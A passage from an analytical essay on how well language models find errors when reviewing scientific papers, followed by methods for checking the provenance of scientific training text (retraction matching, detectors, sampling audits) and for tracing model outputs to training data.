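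The models may have overlooked so many retractions partly because their training text lacked the notices. Gracia found that a scientific corpus didn't mention the retraction for most of the retracted papers it contained. But the 161 articles the models were asked about were prominent, so the training text probably included news of their retractions from other sources. Many of the wrong answers cited the lack of any sign of a retraction in the supplied text. Thelwall takes this to mean that the models searched the title and abstract instead of using what they had learned.

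### Real errors that people had missed

Models have also found errors that nobody planted. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduces SPOT, a collection of papers with errors that their writers later acknowledged or that a retraction notice describes. Xi and colleagues count 91 errors in its 83 papers. Google tested its own reviewing system on 26 of these papers, which contain 29 errors in equations or proofs. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that even a single model call per paper, without the full system, would have caught more than half of these 29 errors before submission.

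This is strong evidence that models can produce grounded critique. Researchers had missed these errors in their own papers, and a stock complaint can't identify a particular false step in a proof. The two open models that Alharbi tested on verified errors did much worse, so performance depends heavily on the model and the errors used.

Google's result has two weaknesses. A language model did the grading, and *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* warns that a model may name the right theorem but give an irrelevant reason. Some of the notices describing the errors are public, so they could have been in a model's training data. Thelwall's results suggest that models seldom recall retractions, but Google used different models.

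In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, Skepthical also made 106 clear-cut objections to the 15 unaltered astrophysics preprints, and only about three were clearly false. The checkers either confirmed the rest or found them ambiguous. Most of the checkers were models, so an astrophysicist might disagree with some of their decisions. Still, Skepthical probably found a good number of real problems in papers that scientists had considered ready to post.

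### What models criticise, and what people criticise

Many models now refer to specific parts of a paper as often as human reviewers do. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus et al., 2026) compared human reviews of 1,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers with reviews by five models. The study counted references to numbered figures, tables, sections and equations, and used a language model to judge whether each review engaged with the paper's mathematics. For the 2025 papers, it also split reviews into separate weaknesses and used another model to judge how many of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised were covered by each machine review.

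| Reviewer | Words per review | References to places in the paper | Reviews that engage with mathematics (%) | Weaknesses per review | Human weaknesses covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 532 | 2.26 | 42.7 | 5.6 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 637 | 0.84 | 28.6 | 4.3 | 70 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 898 | 0.74 | 32.9 | 7.1 | 77 |
| OpenReviewer | 678 | 2.77 | 40.3 | 6.3 | 73 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1,120 | 4.96 | 68.6 | 6.9 | 84 |
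| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1,449 | 2.47 | 75.8 | 10.2 | 93 |

GPT-5 covered nearly all the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, but it also listed almost twice as many as they did, which gave it more chances to match. Żurawicki and colleagues did not check whether the additional ones were right. The four general-purpose models gave no external citations in a standard format. OpenReviewer, the small model that Idahl and Ahmadi fine-tuned on conference reviews, gave a few, and the researchers could verify about a third of them in public databases, almost the same share as for human reviewers' citations. An unverified citation may be invented, incomplete or absent from the databases, so the similar shares don't prove that OpenReviewer's citations are as reliable as the human reviewers'.

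OpenReviewer resembles human reviewers on most of these measures, and its reviews are almost exactly as easy to read as theirs. But when Zubeldia and colleagues ran it on their altered papers, it caught 2 of 177 errors in astrophysics and 3 of 180 in machine learning, the field it was trained on. It received only the first 15 pages of each paper, though half of the machine-learning papers had nine pages or fewer. Nobody gave human reviewers the same test, and they might also miss many of these errors, since conference reviewers rarely check a paper's arithmetic. Still, the result shows that a model can reproduce the form of human reviews, including their references to tables and equations, while finding very few planted errors.

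Yang and colleagues looked at the purposes that criticisms serve. They compared human reviews of 11,560 ICLR 2025 submissions with reviews by Gemma 3 27B, and used a language model to label each weakness and question. The table covers the 600 papers that Gemma 3 also reviewed with the expert prompt:

| Measure | Human reviewers | Gemma 3, standard prompt | Gemma 3, expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
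| Weaknesses about concepts, contribution or significance | 44.6% | 37.7% | 40.6% |
| Depth of argument, from 1 (bare claim) to 5 (answers a counter-argument) | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| Weaknesses that are both high-level and explicitly reasoned | 8.8% | 11.6% | 37.7% |
| Questions that guide a revision | 43.7% | 36.4% | 30.7% |

Compared with human reviewers, Gemma 3 wrote less criticism of a paper's ideas and asked fewer questions that would help the authors revise it. It used explicit argument more often and, in the full comparison, also asked more questions that require authors to connect several parts of a study. The expert prompt closed less than half of the gap in criticism of ideas and widened the gaps on the other three measures.

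Yang and colleagues call weaknesses "expert-like" if they are both high-level and explicitly reasoned. By that measure, Gemma 3 with the expert prompt was about four times as expert-like as the human reviewers. The measure covers only the topic and form of a criticism, so a false objection can count as expert-like. The labels are also uncertain because Gemma 3 supplied them. Its agreement with a human check of 150 weaknesses was low on whether explicit reasoning was present (kappa 0.31). A Qwen model reached 0.73, and most of the main differences between human reviewers and the standard prompt remained with Qwen's labels.

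Other comparisons suggest a similar difference between human and machine comments. Nguyen and colleagues compared the two on 70 papers. People wrote 39 per cent of all comments but 80 per cent of those about novelty and the paper as a whole, while models wrote more than their overall share of comments on experiments, claims and mathematics. *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (2025) likewise found that models were best at spotting limitations in the analysis of results and worst at spotting gaps in the literature review. A model can find a faulty analysis from the paper alone, but it needs outside knowledge to notice missing earlier work.

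Models do at least criticise weaker papers more. Nguyen and colleagues paired strong and weak conference papers, using citations, awards and review scores as signs of quality. GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview made more comments on the weaker paper in 83 per cent of pairs. By contrast, Du and colleagues found that older models rated accepted and rejected papers about equally. But the papers in Nguyen's pairs dated from 2021 and 2022, so the models' training data may have included their reviews or evidence of their reputations.

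### How much a better prompt changes

one another's scores rated 160 reviews of 40 papers. Some of the reviews were by people and the rest by models from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With an ordinary prompt, 18.3 per cent of the machine reviews were of low quality. A revised prompt, which took the model through the evaluation in stages, cut this to 12.4 per cent, close to the 11.9 per cent for human reviews. There were only 40 reviews of each kind, so the fall amounts to two or three reviews. The rise in high-quality reviews, from 31.7 to 60.3 per cent, is more convincing. The figure for human reviews was 67.0 per cent.

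It is less clear that the revised prompt made the criticisms better supported. In a separate automatic test, *PeerCheck* reports that specificity rose from 15.0 to 41.8, while a score for whether evidence supports the review's claims fell from 0.56 to 0.52, a change well within the variation between reviews. A prompt that specified only a human-like style produced the least specific reviews but the highest support score, 0.77, perhaps because vague claims are easier to support. In another check in the same study, however, the revised prompt led to fewer unsupported claims.

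### Models in real peer review

Yang and colleagues describe a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 in which a model gave human reviewers feedback on their reviews. The revised reviews were more specific, informative and useful for making changes. The trial tested the model more as an assistant than as a critic, because a reviewer who has read the paper can reject bad advice.

AAAI, another large AI conference, went further and added model-written reviews to the human ones for its 2026 meeting. Nguyen and colleagues call the early results of such projects promising. According to a comparison by Zubeldia and colleagues, the evaluation of the AAAI pilot included human judgements and an analysis by error type, but no test for false alarms on unaltered papers.

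Nguyen and colleagues also offered the public a version of OpenAIReview that ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and analysed 1,360 of its reviews. Users voted on only 690 of the 27,587 comments, 407 in favour and 283 against. A language model sorted the disliked comments by the likely reason. It classed 38.5 per cent as false positives, 17.3 per cent as trivial and 15.2 per cent as unreasonable requests for detail. Another 22.3 per cent seemed to be correct points that the user had dismissed. Users voted on too few comments for these shares to show how often the comments were wrong overall.

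Rewording a paper can change an AI reviewer's score even if the science stays the same, which is a further risk for conferences that rely on these scores.

### Why the scores cannot identify the cause

With the same short prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 48.6 percentage points more of the astrophysics errors than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two models come from different companies and differ in training text, general ability and the rewards used in later training. A single difference in scores isn't enough to tell how much each of these contributed, and outsiders can't inspect either company's filters.

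Comparing one model's results under two prompts removes some of the uncertainty. The long prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 25.4 points in astrophysics and 40.0 in machine learning, so the model could find many errors that it had missed with the short prompt. But the training data could still partly explain those misses. If most reviews in the corpus don't check calculations, a model may learn not to check them when asked for a referee report, and detailed instructions may override that tendency.

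Citation errors provide the closest thing to a natural experiment on training text. With the long prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 18.2 per cent of them in astrophysics and 57.8 per cent in machine learning. The gap was smaller for Skepthical, which reads the cited papers and caught 46.7 and 53.3 per cent. Zubeldia and colleagues think that the models had learned more of the machine-learning literature. If so, training text affects a model's critiques, although this result concerns how much good text was in the training data, not how much bad text got through the filters. The errors also differed between the fields. Claude Sonnet 4.6 inserted those in astrophysics and Gemini 3.1 Pro those in machine learning. General knowledge was enough to detect 4 of 45 citation errors in astrophysics and 14 of 45 in machine learning.

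OpenReviewer's results seem to fit the claim that models learn the style of criticism from reviews without the substance, but its small size (8 billion parameters) could also explain them. The PaperAudit-Bench detector, another small model trained on review data, caught less than 3 per cent of the errors in either field, and the same two factors could explain its score. Testing the original Llama model on the same papers would show whether training on reviews made any difference.

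Gemma 3's reporting of "clear errors" in almost every article also has four possible explanations. The model may have learned from reviews, which nearly always list weaknesses. Later training may have rewarded it for substantive answers. It may be unable to tell a sound method from a faulty one, or the question may have suggested that there was an error. Each explanation would produce the same high percentages.

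The results count against the strongest version of the claim, that poorly filtered text prevents a model from writing grounded critique. Unless OpenAI's filters are far better than the public ones, GPT-5.5 was trained on retracted papers and careless reviews, and it still caught most of the planted errors in three tests. Stricter filtering might have helped it catch more, but we can't find that out by testing only the finished model.

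## Checking the provenance of scientific text before training

Curators, the people who assemble a training corpus, can look for defects in the text before training a model on it. A document's provenance is the record of where it came from, which version it is, and what has happened to it since. Checking provenance can expose a fabricated study that reads well enough to pass a quality filter.

### Two documents in six steps

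Take two invented documents. One is the fabricated trial of the reading app, which a journal published and later retracted because the pupils never existed. The other is a review of the genuine paper on the app. The reviewer asked for results by starting level, and the authors added that table before publication. A curator could take both through these steps:

| Step | Defect it catches | Fabricated trial | Review of the genuine paper |
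|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the document and its version | Outdated or duplicate copies | The corpus holds a preprint, posted before the journal version | The reviewer read the first submission |
| 2. Match it against records of retractions and corrections | Withdrawn or corrected work | No match by identifier, but a match by title | The reviewed paper has no notice |
| 3. Check that references, tables and figures survived extraction | Claims cut off from their evidence | Tables present, reference list lost | Its table numbers fit only the submission |
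| 4. Keep each review with the version reviewed | True objections that look false | Does not apply | The corpus pairs it with the published paper |
| 5. Estimate machine authorship | Generated text that passes as human | Not flagged | Flagged, though a model may only have polished it |
| 6. Drop, repair or label | – | Drop, or keep with the retraction notice | Pair with the submission and record the flag |

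These checks find only problems that have left a trace. If nobody had exposed the fabricated trial, it would pass all six steps.

### Matching papers to retraction notices

Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers (DOIs) for publications, acquired the Retraction Watch database in September 2023 and made it public. Staff update the file every working day, according to Crossref's *Retraction Watch* documentation. Each row gives a paper's title, date and identifiers, the type of notice (retraction, correction, expression of concern or reinstatement) and the reasons for it. A curator who ignores the type could therefore drop a paper that its journal has reinstated. The file covers corrections and expressions of concern less fully than retractions, so if it lists no correction for a paper, that is weak evidence that the paper never needed one.

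Neither Crossref's nor Retraction Watch's list of retractions was complete when Crossref took over the Retraction Watch database. EASE's *Crossref acquires and opens Retraction Watch data* (2023) reports 14,000 retractions in Crossref's own records, 43,000 in Retraction Watch's, and about 50,000 in the two combined, so only about 7,000 were in both.

Crossref's lookup service now includes retractions from both publishers and Retraction Watch, so the same retraction can appear twice. In Crossref's example, a notice dated 22 April 2023, the publisher's entry gives the identifier of the retracted article, but the Retraction Watch entry (record 44124) gives the identifier of the notice itself. This is probably a misprint in the example, but a program that relied on such an entry would flag the notice and leave the retracted article in the corpus.

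Inera, a company that sells reference checking, says in *Introducing enhanced retraction detection, including matching against the Retraction Watch database* that the most accurate way to find a match is by DOI or by ID in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. But missing identifiers can cause false matches. The database may list a missing DOI as "unavailable" and a missing PubMed ID as 0. A program that treats these as ordinary values could match a sound paper to an unrelated retraction because both have "unavailable" in place of a DOI.

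An identifier also belongs to one version of a work. A preprint usually has a different DOI from the journal article, so a curator who searches only by DOI would miss the preprint of the fabricated trial.

Matching by title and year can find a retracted paper. When Gracia checked 150 such matches, 145 were correct (96.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 92.4 to 98.6). About 3 per cent of matches pointed to another publication of the same work, which would account for nearly all the errors. Whether such a match does harm depends on the reason for the retraction. If a paper was retracted because its pupils were invented, the preprint has the same fault. But if a journal retracted a paper because it had already appeared elsewhere, the other publication may be the one to keep.

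The check measured how many matches were right, not how many retracted papers the method missed. The method could miss papers because Gracia searched only for unique titles of at least 30 characters, and authors sometimes change a title between preprint and publication. A curator could match by identifier first, use titles to look for other versions, and have a person read the doubtful cases. The curator could also check OpenAlex, which marked 392 of Gracia's 397 sampled papers as retracted. The search has to be repeated before each training run, because journals keep retracting papers after a corpus is finished.

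### Lost tables and the wrong version

A program can check whether the extracted text contains every numbered table, figure and appendix that a paper mentions, and whether a paper with citations still has a reference list. Almost every paper in peS2o would fail the reference-list check, so dropping the failures would remove almost all of the collection. It would be better to extract the text again from the original file or, where that is impossible, to add a label listing what is missing. A person should also compare some extracted pages with the originals, because a program may not distinguish joined columns, like those that produced "vegetative electron microscopy", from normal sentences.

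The provenance record for a review should include its date as well as the paper it reviews. Conference reviewers can revise their reviews after the authors reply, so a single review may exist in several versions. Gusev (2026) analysed almost 300,000 ICLR reviews from 2020 to 2027 in *Twice-Told Critiques*. The samples from before 2026 contain final reviews, while those from 2026 and 2027 contain reviews from the discussion phase. Gusev treats only the last two years as directly comparable with each other. A curator who merged all eight years without recording the stage of each review would mix first impressions with reviews that already take the authors' answers into account.

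CLAIMCHECK left out reviews of accepted papers. A curator who wants to include them has to obtain the submitted versions of the papers, or use the authors' replies to remove objections that the revision answered, such as the request for results by starting level. If neither is possible, dropping both the paper and its review is safer than keeping them. Keeping only the review would give the model an example of criticism with no paper to check it against.

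A quick text search can find many reviews paired with the wrong version of a paper. The program searches the paired version for each phrase or number that the review quotes from the paper. If several are missing, the review probably belongs to another version.

### What a detector can tell a curator

Gusev used a detector called MELD and flagged any review that scored higher than 99.9 per cent of 110,080 reviews from before 2023, when few reviewers could have used a language model. At this threshold, MELD flagged all 5,000 generated reviews and at most 0.4 per cent of the older reviews from any one source. But it also flagged 39.5 per cent of human reviews that a model had only polished.

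This matters when a curator decides what to drop. As an invented example, suppose models wrote 200 of 1,000 reviews and polished 300 human ones, and people wrote the other 500 without a model. The detector would flag all 200 generated reviews, about 119 of the polished ones and perhaps 2 of the rest. Almost 38 per cent of the flagged reviews would contain a person's own criticism.

The loss could be large in practice. MELD flagged close to 45 per cent of the ICLR 2026 reviews, more than twice the share that Pangram Labs attributed to models. Polished reviews may explain part of the difference. MELD's developers don't name the sources of the peer reviews they trained it on. If the training data included the older reviews that Gusev used to set the threshold, the threshold is too low and the later figures are too high.

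The share of machine-written reviews may matter even when the individual reviews are sound. Gusev compared the lists of problems raised by two reviewers of the same ICLR paper and measured how much of the shorter list also appeared in the other. This overlap rose from 12.0 per cent in 2026 to 21.3 per cent in 2027. In those two years, it was 4.5 percentage points higher between two reviews flagged as machine-written than between two unflagged ones. The number of different problems that three reviewers raised between them fell from 19.9 to 19.0. These figures depend on how a language model extracted and grouped the problems, and two reviewers who agree may both be right. The results suggest that newer reviews offer less varied training text, but do not show whether they are less grounded.

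Lists of suspicious words are a much worse basis for dropping papers. In Scopus, a large index of publications, Kousha and Thelwall found at least one of their 12 words in the title or abstract of 15.8 per cent of retracted papers from 2024 and 8.1 per cent of published papers. They regard the difference as only a hypothesis to investigate. The words appeared in 262 retracted papers and 245,741 published ones, so dropping every paper with such a word would remove over 900 published papers for each retracted one.

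### Auditing a random sample

Nobody can check millions of documents by hand, but a random sample can put a limit on the share that is defective. If the true defect rate is p, the chance that 300 random documents contain no defect is:

> (1 − p)³⁰⁰

If 1 per cent of documents are defective, a random sample of 300 has a 4.9 per cent chance of containing no defects. A curator who finds none in such a sample can therefore say, with about 95 per cent confidence, that the defect rate is below 1 per cent. For other sample sizes, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of documents.

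The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every defect. If the auditor misses half of them, the limit from 300 clean results is about 2 per cent. Reading a document isn't enough to find a fabricated trial, so each sampled document has to go through the procedure above.

A limit of 1 per cent is also weak protection. In a collection of 39 million papers, it allows up to 390,000 defective ones. About one in 3,200 documents in peS2o is a retracted paper, so a random sample of 300 would contain none of them 91 per cent of the time. An auditor would need to sample about 9,600 documents to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If false text were as rare as in the medical experiment, one part in 100,000, the auditor would need about 300,000 documents, assuming the false ones are of average length.

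Rare documents can do harm if they are concentrated in one subject. Suppose the 39 million papers include 2,000 on reading apps, of which 100 are fabricated. A sample of 300 from the whole collection would have less than a one in a thousand chance of including a fabricated paper, while the same size sample from the papers on reading apps would include about 15. It therefore makes sense to audit by field, source and document type, and to take larger samples where a false result could hurt someone, as in medicine.

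### Whether to drop, repair or label

Removing every known retracted paper from peS2o would hardly shrink it, but would also discard some sound papers. In *Retractions Revisited* (2026), two language models sorted 16,663 retraction notices, and a third settled their 297 disagreements. The models classed 1,540 notices, or 9 per cent, as fraud, which included fabricated data, manipulated images and findings of misconduct. The other notices were unclear or gave reasons such as honest error and authorship disputes.

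An honest error can make a result just as wrong as fabrication can, so fraud is too narrow a criterion for dropping a paper. If a notice casts doubt on a paper's results, the curator can drop the paper or attach the notice. If the journal has issued a correction, the curator should replace the old text with the corrected text. If the notice concerns only authorship, the paper can stay.

The same study matched fraudulent papers with genuine ones from the same journal and year, nearly always on the same topic, and obtained full texts for 800 pairs. Curators could test a quality filter by scoring both papers in each pair. If the genuine paper scored higher only about half the time, the filter would be useless against this kind of fraud.

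One argument for keeping unreliable papers and labelling them is that a model that has never encountered a fabricated trial can't warn a user who relies on it. A paper paired with its retraction notice would also give the model an example of grounded critique. In Thelwall's tests, models seldom recognised retracted articles unaided. But labels in a prompt helped most of the models Gracia tested, and labels for websites helped in pretraining.

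Nobody seems to have tested retraction labels in training text, and a model might learn the false result despite the label. The label could also get separated from the text, because developers often cut long papers into pieces for training and a notice at the top would appear only in the first piece. Each piece therefore needs its own label. Until someone tests labelling, dropping fabricated studies is the safer choice for a general corpus, and a labelled copy is worth keeping for experiments.

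All these rules can disadvantage lesser-known journals. Ranking journals by their number of retractions would place those that investigate complaints and retract fake papers below those that ignore complaints. Small journals may not register DOIs, so dropping every paper without one would remove their work regardless of its quality. Gusev warns that detectors may make different errors for writers with different language backgrounds. A curator can look for these effects by comparing the share of dropped documents across countries, languages and publishers.

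### What corpus builders record now

Most existing documentation describes whole datasets. *DebugLM* (2026) names two common forms: dataset cards, which summarise a dataset's origin and contents, and large audits of licences. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of AI datasets, carries out such audits.

According to *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026), the large open corpus Common Pile consists of openly licensed documents. Dolma 3, the large open corpus behind Olmo 3, has a licence that covers the collection, but some of its documents are not openly licensed. Curators can use a licence to check who may use a text, but they cannot judge the text's reliability from it, because even a report of a fabricated trial could have a valid open licence.

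Developers also judge a corpus by the models trained on it. *Dolma* (2024) describes a corpus that includes peS2o. The final validation step was to train a model with about a billion parameters on the corpus. This model beat its closest comparison model on four of eight general benchmarks and on average. Such a test can show that a corpus is useful overall, but it is unlikely to reveal a few thousand retracted papers.

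The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In its July 2025 template for the summary, the European Commission asks them to name large public datasets and list the web domains that supplied the most scraped text, generally the top 10 per cent. A provider can complete the template without knowing which papers journals have retracted or which version of a paper a reviewer read.

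The procedure above needs a record for each document. The record would include the document's identifier and version, the date of the last search for notices, the parts lost in extraction, the name and score of any detector, and the curator's decision. For a review, it would also include the identifier of the version reviewed and the stage at which the reviewer wrote. Gracia proposes one of these elements, a field linking each document to any correction or retraction notice. Crossref already publishes the retraction data, so most of the work would be keeping identifiers attached to the text.

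### Tracing a critique back to its sources

If a defect gets through anyway, a developer may want to know which documents led to a bad critique. One approach is to search the corpus for the model's exact words. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine built on a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows it. All copies of a phrase are next to each other, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last.

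The index takes 7 bytes per token. Indexing a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens took about 10 terabytes and two days on a machine with 128 processor cores, after which a count took less than 20 milliseconds. Barmina and colleagues needed 52 terabytes and 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours to index Dolma 3, a larger corpus. That would be about three weeks on a machine of the same size.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) applies this search to whole answers. The program finds the longest passages in an answer that also occur word for word in the model's training text, keeps those with the least common combinations of words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. With 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage, this took 4.46 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens.

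A matching passage in a training document doesn't prove that the document caused the model's answer, as Liu and colleagues warn. Short matches occur by chance. Barmina and colleagues found that sentences that don't appear in full in the training data still shared passages of 6.5 to 8 tokens with it on average, and up to 49. "The evaluation is not sufficiently robust" is about as long as the average chance match. And if thousands of reviews contain the phrase, removing any one of them would probably not change the answer.

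The lack of a match also proves little. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it did much worse than a rival method because every new name interrupted the match. A stock complaint would escape detection in the same way if the model replaced the name of the criticised method.

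The other approach estimates influence, meaning how much the model's output would change if a training text had been absent. Retraining the model once for every document would be impossible, so researchers approximate the result:

> influence = gᵀ(output) × H⁻¹ × g(training text)

Here g is a gradient, which describes how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect its loss on a text. If the gradients for the training text and the output point in similar directions, learning the training text also made the output more probable. H is a matrix that corrects for the curvature of the loss. For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so every practical method simplifies it.

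In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each of 365 million training passages influenced a language model's output. They compressed each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, which comes to about 48 terabytes in total if each number takes two bytes. An ordinary keyword search was better than these estimates at finding passages that stated a fact, but the estimates were better at finding passages that made the model more likely to state it. The researchers checked this by training the model for one more step on each passage. A passage that contains a claim may therefore not be the one that leads a model to repeat it.

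The estimates can be wrong. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models with and without the sentences that linked two names, such as Paris and France. They then looked at facts that a model learned only when those sentences were present. At most 35 per cent of the ten sentences ranked as most influential mentioned both names. In models trained on Wikipedia, one of the better methods mostly picked sentences with only one of the names. Such sentences can be relevant, since a model may learn from frequent mentions of Paris that it is a likely answer, but they are poor evidence of where the model learned the fact.

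The study took 1,730 GPU hours, although its largest training set had only 5.6 billion tokens. Checking the estimates by retraining took about 5,700 hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026). Different methods can also give different answers, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make.

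*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) examined pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. It estimated which texts made a response possible for the pretrained model, but these estimates can't explain why the finished assistant gives that response rather than another. For a reviewing model, that may depend on the reviews or rewards used in later training.

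Nobody appears to have applied either approach to critiques of scientific papers, and the closest work concerns other kinds of text. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration* (2024) traced hallucinated summaries to training examples and reports a score of 93.49 per cent, where 50 is chance. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) counted about 132,000 book reviews from Goodreads in the DCLM corpus, but this shows only that models were exposed to them. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to trace style as well as facts, as a study of expert-sounding criticism would need to do.

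Such a study could use a small open model fine-tuned on public reviews, so that retraining takes little compute. Researchers would collect the model's false objections and rank the training reviews by their estimated influence on those objections. They would then train one new copy without the top-ranked reviews and another without the same number of randomly chosen reviews. If the first copy made clearly fewer false objections than the second while finding as many real faults, the top-ranked reviews would have been part of the cause.
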